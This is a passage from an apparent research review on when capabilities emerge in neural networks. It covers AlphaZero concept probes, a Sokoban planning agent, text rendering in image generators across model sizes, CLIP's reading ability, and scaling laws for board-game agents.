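Kramnik found that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost games by misjudging exchanges, while the version from 32,000 steps evaluated material soundly. The version from 64,000 steps judged king safety better than the one from 32,000 and seemed somewhat stronger in every respect. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes took material that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well, and won. The value output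 followed the same order, with material before king safety.

He also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which depend on short forcing sequences, before positional play, which depends on long-term advantages. To test this, he chose ten tactical and ten positional openings, and the researchers played 1,000 games from each set for each pairing.

| Versions compared | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo gain |
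|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The gains were slightly larger in tactical openings, which the researchers call circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's view. The evidence is weak because the difference comes from draws. In positional openings, the version from 64,000 steps won 64 games for every loss to its predecessor, compared with 20 in tactical openings. Positional openings may lead to more draws, which would reduce the rating gain even if AlphaZero was learning positional play just as fast.

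Based on the tactical figures, playing strength rose by about 11 rating points per 1,000 steps in the first interval and about 2 in the second. The gain from each doubling of training also fell by more than half. Strength was therefore rising faster in the earlier interval, when many concepts were becoming readable. The researchers don't report how much the rating changed before 32,000 steps, so these figures can't show whether strength jumped when the concepts first started to become readable.

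### Runs from different starting points

The researchers repeated the probes on a second training run, and the concepts developed in much the same way. The rapid change in openings also appeared in other runs. The timing is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one random starting point, although two runs are too few to show how much it varies.

The move the network came to prefer varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins with 1. e4, Black has two good third moves, bringing out a knight (the Berlin defence) and advancing the a-pawn. After a million training steps, two of four runs gave the knight move about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. The two moves are close in quality, according to chess theory. Someone who had watched the first two runs could have predicted that a third would settle on a sensible move, but not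 which one.

AlphaZero's choice of first move also narrowed during training, though to a lesser extent. Three runs ended with policies about as spread out as an even choice among seven or eight moves, down from 20 at the start. Human players broadened their choices over time. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always opened with 1. e4, but by the end of the twentieth century top players used a wider range of first moves. The order in which people learned about openings would therefore have been a poor guide to the order in which AlphaZero learned about them.

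### Limits of the probing study

A successful probe shows only a correlation. The activations may contain something that usually accompanies the concept in human games rather than the concept itself, and the network may not use that information when it chooses a move. Testing this by changing the position is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. Moving a threatened queen to safety, for instance, may expose the king to check. Changing the activations directly could put the network into a state that never occurs in play.

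There is also no fixed value of *r²* at which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues say that a sharp jump to a high score seems to them stronger evidence that the network is computing a concept. That is reasonable, but it could make concepts that appear suddenly easier to recognise than those that appear gradually. When the score rises gradually, the point in training at which the concept is said to appear depends on the chosen threshold.

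The timing also depends on the training settings. A random network played the first batch of self-play games, but those games supplied only about 250 steps of training, so they did not cause the long wait before the openings changed. By step 25,000, the researchers had replaced the self-play network 25 times. They expect the change to come at a different step if the network is replaced more or less often, so a figure such as 25,000 steps describes this training set-up rather than chess or AlphaZero in general.

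Probes for human concepts also miss concepts that humans have not named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to find new concepts without human labels, and four top grandmasters got better at applying them after studying examples. AlphaZero could learn such concepts gradually or suddenly during training, and none of the what-when-where plots would show it.

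### Behaviour before probes in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied a smaller AlphaZero trained on Hex, a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain. The study adds a direct comparison between what probes can find in the network and what the program can do.

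The researchers chose nine concepts from guides for human players. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces that can be connected through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other. For each concept, the researchers trained probes and built test positions. For the bridge and other useful patterns, AlphaZero wins the test position if it uses the concept correctly and loses otherwise. They ran both kinds of test on 21 checkpoints.

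AlphaZero began to improve on the test positions about halfway through training, first with search and later with its policy alone. The probes improved after that. Lovering and colleagues infer that search finds a concept first and the network then learns it by imitating the search. AlphaZero's training method would suggest the same order for chess openings.

The skill was already visible in play when the probes began to detect it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use probes as an early warning. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the test positions measured the program with search, while the probes measured the network alone. The researchers also dated the first improvement by a 5% rise over the starting score, and with 21 checkpoints they could date it only to within about a twentieth of the run.

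The researchers also measured how often the correct move scored more than one standard deviation above the average move, and this proportion did begin to rise before AlphaZero passed the tests. For the bridge, the skill became usable about 60% of the way through training. AlphaZero passes a test only if it chooses the right move, so that move can become steadily more likely without affecting the pass rate until it overtakes the alternatives. Measuring how strongly the program prefers a move can therefore reveal progress that a pass-or-fail test hides.

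The network learned which cells are neighbours only after its play had begun to improve, although the researchers had suspected it might learn this first. Concepts of different complexity developed at about the same time, with no obvious order, unlike in chess, where material came before king safety. Some knowledge was still incomplete at the end of training. AlphaZero made moves that could not affect the result in 25% of the tests designed to detect such moves. Its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so it has little reason to avoid a wasted move when it is already winning.

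Like the chess researchers, Lovering and colleagues did not test whether changing a concept inside the network would change how it played.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on an agent that plays Sokoban, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible, so it helps to plan ahead. Unlike AlphaZero, this agent has no search procedure and no explicit model of the game, so any planning it does must be learned and happen inside its network.

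The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a map of the agent's future route. The probes did much better with the agent's activations than with the board alone. In many puzzles, the routes on the map grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive rounds of computation until they met.

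To test whether the agent used these maps, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a longer one. They then altered the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to steer the agent towards the longer route. When the route was the agent's own path, it took the longer one and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer altered, compared with about 30% for similar changes in random directions. When the route was one along which the agent pushed a box, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. Such interventions give much stronger evidence that a network uses a concept than a probe alone.

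The agent trained on 250 million moves, and the researchers examined a checkpoint after every million for the first 50 million. The internal plans mostly formed early in this period, then improved slightly over the rest of training. The researchers also tested for planning in the agent's behaviour by making it wait five steps before moving and counting how many more puzzles it solved, since an agent that plans can use the extra time to improve its plan. The benefit from waiting appeared at about the same point in training as the internal plans, and checkpoints with more readable plans benefited more.

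Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent reliably benefits from extra time only when its plans are sufficiently formed. The plans may therefore be a precondition for the skill, but the two developed so close together in time that a probe would have given little advance notice. Unlike the probes in the chess study, these probes predict what the agent will do, and an untrained agent's behaviour may be hard to predict because it is erratic. Some of the early rise in probe accuracy could therefore come from the agent becoming more consistent rather than from better planning.

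### Concepts or memorised patterns

A network that recognises king safety only in familiar positions has learned a narrower concept than a chess player's. Chess960 can be used to test for this because it keeps the ordinary rules but shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, which makes memorised openings useless.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a large chess transformer for six concepts, including control of the centre. The network was trained on positions evaluated by Stockfish rather than through self-play. They trained their probes on standard positions and tested them on 240 expert-chosen Chess960 positions. They report that accuracy fell by 10% to 20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But their detailed results show smaller falls, from about 1.5 to 12 percentage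 points, and the probes usually kept most of their accuracy above chance.

The fall may also be due more to the probes than to the network. A probe trained only on standard positions can learn to rely on features that accompany a concept in those positions but are missing in Chess960, even if the network represents the concept equally well in both. The probes in the AlphaZero study may have relied on such features too, because the study trained and tested them on positions from standard human games.

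Tests of actual play give mixed results. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which introduced the network that Lomasov and colleagues probed, reports that a smaller version had an Elo rating of 2054 in standard blitz chess but 1539 in Chess960. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a similar network that chose legal moves 99.36% of the time in Chess960. Its ratings on the chess site Lichess were similar in both games, 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess. But against weakened versions of Stockfish, it placed third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960.

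Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both games. If so, the Lichess ratings make the network look more adaptable than it is. The network seems to have learned the rules in general, but its strategy seems more closely tied to familiar positions.

The network learned those rules in stages. At first it gave nearly equal probability to every move, and then it learned to move only its own pieces. It could pick a legal move in familiar positions before it could in unfamiliar ones, and it learned to identify all the legal moves later still. Most of the change came early in training, followed by slow improvement. After a long delay, AlphaZero's openings also changed quickly and then slowly, but this network had no opponent and no search, so the pattern does not require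 self-play.

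## Image generators compared across sizes, from garbled to legible text

The cases so far track progress over training time within a single run. Google's 2022 image generator Parti is a well-known case in which a skill seemed to appear with model size. Its developers trained versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters on the same data. In the side-by-side images they published, only the largest version correctly wrote "Welcome Friends!" on a sign worn by a kangaroo and "Very Deep Learning" on a green sign at the Grand Canyon.

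### Parti at four sizes

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, treat drawing as a form of translation. In their model, Parti, a text encoder reads the prompt as word pieces from a vocabulary of 16,000. A decoder then produces 1,024 image tokens one after another, each chosen from 8,192 learned visual patterns, and a separate module turns the finished sequence into pixels. All four versions of Parti shared that module, so it can't explain why one wrote better than the others. The models learned to write from ordinary captioned pictures, without data prepared specially for the purpose.

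The standard measure of image error is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts 30,000 generated images and 30,000 real ones into lists of features, and FID is the distance between the distributions of the two sets of features. Lower scores are better, and a random sample of real photographs scores 2.47.

| Parameters | Of which text encoder (approximate) | FID | Fall in FID per doubling of size |
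|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 150 million | 14.10 | |
| 750 million | 150 million | 10.71 | 3.1 |
| 3 billion | 600 million | 8.10 | 1.3 |
| 20 billion | 3.2 billion | 7.23 | 0.3 |

FID and training loss both fell with each increase in model size, but FID fell least between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, where the writing became legible. Someone who followed FID alone would have expected little from the largest model. The training loss is an average over all 1,024 image tokens, and lettering fills only a small part of most pictures, so a large gain in spelling could have little effect on it. Ganguli and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where a smooth overall measure can hide a jump in one skill.

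The encoder sizes in the table follow from the layer counts and widths that Yu and colleagues give. Between the models with 350 million and 750 million parameters, only the decoder grew. Between those with 3 billion and 20 billion, the encoder grew about fivefold and the decoder about sevenfold, so the comparison can't show which part caused the improvement.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Only two of the published prompts asked for a written phrase, and the paper includes no spelling scores for the four model sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model could have spelled a short phrase correctly one time in five or one time in a thousand. The paper also has no model between 3 and 20 billion parameters, a nearly sevenfold gap, so how spelling accuracy changes in that range is unknown.

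Each published image was also the best match to its prompt among 16 from the same version of Parti, as ranked by another model, CoCa. If a generator spells a sign correctly in 2% of its images, the chance that at least one of 16 is correct is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%. If it is right 20% of the time, the chance is 97%. With perfect selection, the first generator would usually look incapable and the second would look reliable, even though it misspells the sign in 80% of its images. CoCa's selection is imperfect, but selection of this kind can make a moderate improvement look like a change from failure to success.

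Yu and colleagues call text rendering "often hit-or-miss" even in the largest model, with a few wrong letters common in simple prompts and more errors in complicated scenes. In one of their examples of failure, the model had to paint the words "Fly an airplane" on a wall, and in one image it drew an airplane instead.

The four versions may have differed in more than size. Yu and colleagues found that pretraining the text encoder on ordinary text and captions improved the 3-billion-parameter model's loss, so they made this the default for the 20-billion-parameter model. They don't make clear whether the smaller models in the comparison were also pretrained this way. They describe the benefit as marginal, which suggests that pretraining wasn't decisive, but it could still have affected spelling more than it affected average loss.

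Five people judged each pair of images from the 3-billion and 20-billion models on a much larger set of about 1,600 prompts. The majority preferred the larger model's image for realism on 56.8% of prompts and for its match to the prompt on 62.7%. On the project's website, Google Research gives 63.2% and 75.9% for the same comparison. In the paper, those figures come from comparing the 20-billion model with a system that retrieves the closest picture from the training data, so the website is probably wrong.

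Since 50% would mean no difference, the overall advantage was moderate. It was especially large for prompts involving writing and symbols, which supports the impression from the published images. But raters were choosing between two images, and they can prefer a sign with one wrong letter to a sign with five even though neither is correct.

### Encoders that never see letters

Most image generators of the time had no direct information about spelling, which may be why their text was garbled. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, call their text encoders character-blind. Before such an encoder receives a prompt, a program splits the prompt into word pieces and replaces each piece with an identification number. Common words usually become a single number, which contains no information about their letters. The encoder can learn a word's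 meaning from its context, but it has to infer the spelling from indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists and typing errors on web pages may supply some of this evidence.

A letter-aware encoder receives the letters themselves. Liu and colleagues used ByT5, which reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters.

WikiSpell, a test built for the study, measures how well the encoders can spell. The model receives a word from the online dictionary Wiktionary and has to write it with spaces between the letters. It gets credit only if the whole answer is right. The words fall into five groups by how common they are, with 1,000 test words in each. The results below are percentages, listed from smallest to largest model.

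| Model and test conditions | Sizes | Commonest 1% of words | Rarest half of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, character-blind, encoder frozen | 250 million to 11 billion | 14, 12, 50, 66 | 29, 22, 64, 65 |
| T5, character-blind, all parameters trained | 250 million to 11 billion | 36, 46, 62, 68 | 75, 77, 88, 90 |
| PaLM, character-blind, 20 examples in the prompt | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 84, 99, 100 | 69, 97, 99 |
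| ByT5, letter-aware, encoder frozen | 300 million to 13 billion | 97, 95, 97, 98 | 97, 95, 99, 98 |

In the frozen condition, the encoder's parameters stay fixed while the rest of the model trains on other words. This is much like probing the encoder's output for the information that an image generator with a frozen encoder depends on.

T5 was worse at spelling the most common words than rarer ones, even though it saw the common words more often in training, because of how it splits words into pieces. It keeps 87% of the words in the most common group as a single piece, but splits rarer words into several short pieces whose spelling is easier to learn.

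With a frozen encoder, T5's accuracy on the most common words rises from 12% to 50% between the second and third sizes, which looks abrupt. When Liu and colleagues trained all the parameters, accuracy rose fairly steadily across the same four sizes, from 36% to 46%, 62% and 68%. A multilingual relative of T5, tested with a frozen encoder, also improved steadily on English words, scoring 7%, 32%, 54% and 71% across its four sizes. The apparent jump in T5 therefore depends on the model family and the test conditions as well as on size.

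PaLM is a different kind of model from T5 and learned the task from 20 examples in its prompt, so its results don't extend T5's curve. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM is smaller than the largest T5 but spelled common words better. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model that isn't given the individual letters needs more than 100 billion parameters to spell near-perfectly. The threshold depends on what counts as near-perfect, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored at least 97% on every group of English words. Size helped less in other languages. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached only 63% in Thai, while ByT5 scored 99% at every size.

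ByT5's scores barely change with size. Spelling looked like a skill that needed scale only in models whose input hid the letters.

### Giving the generator the letters

Liu and colleagues then tested whether text encoders that spell better help image generators render text more accurately. They trained five image generators on the same 400 million captioned images for the same number of steps and varied only the frozen text encoder. Two generators used character-blind T5 encoders, two used ByT5, and one combined the largest T5 encoder with a small ByT5.

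Each generator drew four signs for each of 500 words, and optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images, checked whether the whole word was correct. Letter-aware encoders raised accuracy from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The 75% seems to come from a version of Google's Imagen, a character-blind generator that had trained 6.6 times longer. The gain on common words was larger, at more than 25 percentage points, in the more tightly controlled comparison with the T5 generators. OCR errors probably made the measured gains too small, because when Liu and colleagues checked by eye, 34% of the images marked wrong for the largest ByT5 generator were correct, compared with 9% for the largest T5 generator.

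Size did little to explain these gains. The smaller ByT5 encoder had 43% fewer parameters than the larger T5 but still produced much better text. The combined encoder added only 220 million parameters to T5's 4.6 billion (4.8%), and this was enough to supply the missing information. Raters judged that T5's images matched general prompts better than ByT5's on 60% of prompts, but they found no clear difference between T5 and the combined encoder.

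The mistakes also suggest that the encoder lacks spelling information. In a test of 23 irregular verbs, T5 generators wrote a regular past tense, such as "fighted" for "fought", in 11% of the images. ByT5 generators never did this. The T5 generators also got at least 10% of the most common words wrong in all four images, while the ByT5 generators got every common word right in at least one. The largest T5 generator never spelled "exquisite" correctly in more than 100 attempts. If the only problem were poorly drawn letters, some of those attempts should have succeeded.

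These results weaken the claim that legible text needs scale. A character-blind generator may well need a very large encoder to infer spelling, but a small character-aware encoder can provide the same information directly. They don't show that a tiny generator can render text well, because the combined model still included a large T5 encoder and a separate image module.

A generator that knows the letters can still draw them incorrectly. All the models sometimes dropped, repeated, merged or misshaped letters, and all struggled with long phrases. Liu and colleagues attribute these layout errors to the image module. In *STRICT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note a common explanation for such errors in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. These models are better at making neighbouring parts of an image fit together than at coordinating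 distant ones, and a line of text requires both.

A generator also needs to be trained on the letters it has to draw. The ByT5 generator followed a request for a sign with the word for "dog" in Greek, Russian or Chinese well enough to draw a sign, but it couldn't write the word. About 95% of the captions in its training data were in English.

It is uncertain whether the encoder's lack of letter information explains the difference between Parti's sizes. Parti's encoder was character-blind too, but it was trained together with the decoder, while Liu and colleagues kept theirs frozen, a limitation they acknowledge, citing Parti as the example. An encoder that keeps training on pictures could learn spellings from the words that appear in them, and a larger one might learn more of them. Results on WikiSpell give some reason to doubt that this would work well for common words. Training all of the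 largest T5's parameters raised its accuracy from 65% to 90% on rare words, but only from 66% to 68% on the most common, because learning to spell one single-token word helps little with another. The encoder could still learn those words one at a time from millions of captioned pictures. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the lack of letter information explains the difference, which would require retraining Parti at two or more sizes with a letter-aware encoder.

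### Changing only the encoder's size

A more recent experiment, *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), measured spelling while changing only the size of the text encoder. The researchers kept the image module of the generator FLUX.1-dev fixed and replaced its T5 encoder with smaller versions.

The researchers trained each small encoder by distillation. At every step of generation, the image module made two predictions from the same partly finished image, one guided by the original encoder and one by the smaller encoder. Training adjusted the small encoder to bring the two predictions closer. They then tested each version on 1,000 prompts, such as one asking for a panda holding a board with a short phrase on it.

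| T5 encoder | Characters correct | Words correct | Whole phrases correct | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 million) | 31.9% | 12.0% | 9.3% | 25.10 |
| Base (220 million) | 69.3% | 42.4% | 35.6% | 24.32 |
| Large | 69.5% | 43.8% | 36.3% | 24.19 |
| XL (3 billion) | 77.8% | 57.7% | 48.8% | 23.17 |
| XXL (11 billion, the original) | 76.7% | 59.3% | 51.2% | 22.36 |

From the smallest encoder to the largest, whole-phrase spelling accuracy rose more than fivefold, while FID, a measure of general image quality where lower is better, fell by only 11%. This is better evidence for the pattern seen in Parti than Parti's own results, because it includes a spelling score and many more prompts.

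The largest gain came between 60 and 220 million parameters, where phrase accuracy nearly quadrupled. Accuracy hardly changed at the next size, then rose again at 3 billion. Wang and colleagues write that the ability starts to collapse below a certain size. Whole-phrase scoring can exaggerate such a collapse because one wrong letter makes the whole phrase count as wrong, but the share of correct characters also more than doubled between the same two sizes. The character score is imperfect too, because it compares phrases position by position, so a missing letter near the start can make all the later ones count as wrong.

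Even so, the rise from 9% to 36% over a nearly fourfold increase in size still fell short of competence, and the 11-billion-parameter encoder failed on almost half of the phrases. The size at which spelling collapses also applies only to copies of T5 trained by this method to guide an existing image module. A generator trained from the start with a small encoder might adapt to it, and the smallest encoder might have improved with more training.

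The image module matters too, but the evidence on its size is less direct. Li, Zou and colleagues (*On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024) trained image modules of 0.4 to 4 billion parameters with the same text encoder. Larger modules generally scored higher on following the prompt, and the researchers fitted functions that predict this score from model size, data and computing power. They didn't measure spelling, so the ability to write legible text could have jumped even though prompt-following improved smoothly. Parti's FID may have hidden a similar jump.

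*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tested newer encoders, using language models of different sizes. Larger ones improved overall performance, but here too some skills gained much more than others. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) argues that the encoder limits how much information the rest of the generator can use. That fits the WikiSpell results if the limit depends on the encoder's input as well as its size.

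### Training data, rewards and image decoders

In one test, Wang and colleagues kept the encoder at 220 million parameters and changed the prompts used for distillation. The score was the average of character, word and phrase accuracy.

The score was 3.0% when the researchers trained only on prompts chosen for attractive images, and 1.3% when they trained only on prompts about objects and their relationships. Prompts that asked for written text raised it to 43.4%, and a mixture of all three kinds raised it to 49.1%. In the size comparison, the 60-million-parameter encoder scored about 18% on the same measure and the 11-billion-parameter original about 62%, so the choice of training prompts made about as much difference as a more than hundredfold change in size. The training method also mattered. An encoder of the same size scored only 0.35% when the researchers trained it on all three kinds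 of prompt to copy the original encoder's output directly, without using the image module.

The test prompts used the same template as the text prompts in training, which probably helped. But without that training, someone could easily have concluded that 220 million parameters were too few for the skill.

Chinese is a harder test of how much practice a generator needs, because it has thousands of characters and many are rare. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator with 20 billion parameters in its image module. It drew 97.3% of common characters correctly, but only 40.5% of less common ones and 6.5% of the rarest group. If each character counts as a separate skill, that order fits Zhao's simple model, in which a network learns the most frequently needed skills first. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a smaller generator, with 6 billion parameters, whose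 developers built a test by the same procedure. They report that the model covers more Chinese characters, including rare ones, than the major open and commercial systems.

LongCat's developers split any text inside quotation marks into single characters before it reached the encoder, which they report made learning faster and reduced the data needed. They also generated more than 10 million practice images of text on simple backgrounds. During training, they monitored accuracy for each character and showed the model more examples of those it got wrong. The report doesn't separate the effects of these changes, and the two generators differ in other ways, but LongCat's reported coverage suggests that the ability to draw rare characters doesn't depend on model size alone.

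Later work has also improved text without enlarging the generator. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) reports that further training Qwen-Image by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether OCR could read the requested text, raised its score on a test of long text from 0.920 to 0.967. *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on 6.35 million images containing English text and produces a rough visual plan before drawing. It reached 80.07% accuracy on one benchmark, the highest of all the systems compared, including commercial ones. Because the model was trained specifically to write text, this result doesn't show that a small model is as good overall.

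The module that converts image tokens into pixels can also limit how legible text is. In *Residual Decoder Adapter* (2026), an improved version of this module raised OCR accuracy from 58.04% to 66.48% without changing the tokens. Some lettering had therefore been lost after the generator had produced the tokens. Parti's four versions shared this module, so it could have limited all of them.

Among finished models, size and legibility are now only loosely related. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) gives these scores on a test of long English text, where 1 is perfect. A plus sign separates the sizes of a model's two main parts.

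| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 7 billion | 0.019 |
| BLIP3-o | 7 + 1.4 billion | 0.021 |
| BAGEL | 7 + 7 billion | 0.373 |
| X-Omni | 7 billion | 0.900 |
| Qwen-Image | 7 + 20 billion | 0.943 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 8 billion | 0.979 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro | More than 200 billion | 0.982 |

Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters range from almost complete failure to almost perfect text. They differ in design, training data and date, so the table doesn't show what causes the gap, but it does show that a model of this size can write legibly. The two HiDream models are the closest to a size comparison, and the larger one scored only 0.003 higher with more than 25 times the parameters. The smaller one was already near the top of the scale, so a harder test might show a larger difference. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model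 with training focused on text was comparable to models of about 20 billion.

A reader who compared only the first and last rows of this table might wrongly conclude that long, legible text appears somewhere between 7 and 200 billion parameters. The Parti comparison could lead to a similar mistake because it includes only four sizes, although its models at least shared their data and basic design.

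### Learning to read during training

In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model's ability to read text in images, rather than generate it, changes during training. They studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, and used a set of 3,000 sentences to test whether it could match a picture of a written sentence to the same sentence in plain text.

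Recognition of ordinary objects improved steadily from early in training, but reading accuracy stayed near zero until about 200 million training examples, then rose sharply. The researchers trained models on totals of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion examples, and reading appeared after about the same number of examples in all three runs. This was 78% of the way through the shortest run but only 16% of the way through the longest, so the number of examples mattered more than the position in the training schedule. Each run had 32 evenly spaced checkpoints, 8 million examples apart in the shortest run and 40 million apart in the longest, which limits how precisely the change can be located. The test also gave credit only when the correct sentence ranked first, so it would have missed earlier improvements in that sentence's rank.

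When Park and colleagues added 114 publicly available models to their own, they found that reading appeared at around 40% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. This held across different designs and training sets. A developer could track that score to get a rough idea of when reading was likely to appear, although the researchers found the relationship only after training the models.

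Models learned a broader form of reading much more slowly. Their accuracy at matching a picture of a written sentence to a photograph of the scene the sentence described rose gradually, to only about 10% after more than a billion examples. The same models exceeded 70% on the easier test, which they could pass by recognising a few words.

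## Game and control agents compared across sizes

The evidence from Parti consists of four models and a few published pictures, whereas agents for simple board games take so little compute to train that one researcher can compare hundreds of them. The strength of these board game agents mostly grows smoothly with size and compute, but agents that control simulated robots have improved in jumps at particular network depths. The two groups of studies measure success differently, which may explain part of the contrast.

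### Hex on boards of different sizes

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots and rated them with about 700 million games. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly at these board sizes, so Jones set perfect play at 0 Elo.

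For each board, Jones plotted the best rating any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. This "compute frontier" starts flat at the level of random play, then climbs by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattens again at perfect play. During the climb, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games.

The compute needed for perfect play grows about sevenfold with each step in board size, such as from 7×7 to 8×8. Jones writes that the compute needed to do better than random grows fourfold per step, but the fitted curve implies only about twofold. By that curve, going from random to perfect play takes three times as much compute on the 3×3 board and more than 4,000 times as much on the 9×9 board. The slope is the same on both boards, and progress on the small one looks abrupt because there is so little to learn.

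Jones also fitted the curve to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict results on the larger ones. The error shrank exponentially as more small boards went into the fit. This is useful because performance is flat at first. Agents with too little compute for the 9×9 board all play about equally badly, so their ratings can't be used to predict the later improvement, whereas results from smaller boards can.

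Before the experiment, Jones did not know whether performance would show "spikes", which might mean that an agent had gained some key insight. None appeared, although Jones cautions that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. The frontier could also hide spikes because it takes the best rating across all the training runs. The rating in each run follows a rough S-shape, but if many runs rise steeply at different amounts of compute, their upper edge can still slope gently. A rating also covers the whole game, so it can rise steadily while an agent learns individual tactics quickly.

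In a toy model that Jones credits to Paul Christiano, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player's best number improves only in jumps, but its odds of winning change smoothly with compute. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time, and one with ten times as many wins ten games out of eleven. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this kind of independent sampling as a reference line because it gains exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. Jones's agents did slightly better than that. Jones acknowledges that the model's resemblance to Hex may be a coincidence.

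### Other board games, and two where growth reverses

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar growth in playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago, two games won by completing a line of pieces. They varied the width of AlphaZero's network from 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each training run six times. With ample training, ratings rose by about 350 Elo for each tenfold increase in parameters. When they chose the best network size for each compute budget, ratings rose by 220 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute.

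The figures for the two games were almost identical, although a player has at most 7 possible moves in Connect Four and 288 in Pentago. In Connect Four, the trend broke only when agents came within about 10 Elo of a perfect player. The gain from compute was less than half of what Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but suggest the cause may be the type of game or the fact that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider.

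Steady growth in Elo can look much more sudden when measured by games won. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that chess programs may keep gaining Elo long after they win practically every game against humans. If an agent gains 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, raising its win rate against a fixed opponent from 10% to 90% takes 34 times as much compute. At 220 Elo per tenfold increase, the same rise takes roughly 3,000 times as much.

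Neumann and Gros measured the network's loss on positions labelled by a program that solves the game, and found that it predicted growth in playing strength poorly. Developers of language models use loss to forecast how larger models will perform, but that approach would have worked badly here.

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros investigated whether the smooth growth in playing strength with network size comes from how often each board position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the *n*th most common position is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0. If α is 1, the tenth most common position occurs a tenth as often as the most common. Words in a language typically follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law. When they changed how randomly the trained agents chose their moves, both the frequency pattern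 and the benefit of a larger network changed.

The quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain the smooth loss of language models, assumes that a network learns the most frequently needed skills first and learns each skill all at once. Results from the board games support the first assumption. Networks predicted the outcome best from the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest for a conventional search program to solve. The second assumption did not hold for positions. Accuracy declined gradually from common positions to rare ones, with no sharp boundary between learned and unlearned ones. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because positions are not independent skills.

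The same paper reports that in Checkers and in Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then suddenly began to fall. Oware agents trained with other settings earned higher ratings, so the agents had not reached perfect play.

In both games, players remove pieces from the board, so many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, which become some of the most common positions. Larger Oware networks predicted the outcome better from late positions but worse from early ones, which matter more for winning. The largest network improved on early positions at first, then got worse as training continued. Neumann and Gros suspect that it forgot what it had learned about openings. However, removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, so this explanation is incomplete.

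Extrapolating from the smaller Oware networks would have overestimated the performance of the larger ones. The unusual pattern of positions follows from the rules, so it might help predict the same problem in other games, but two games are too few to establish that.

### Intrinsic performance

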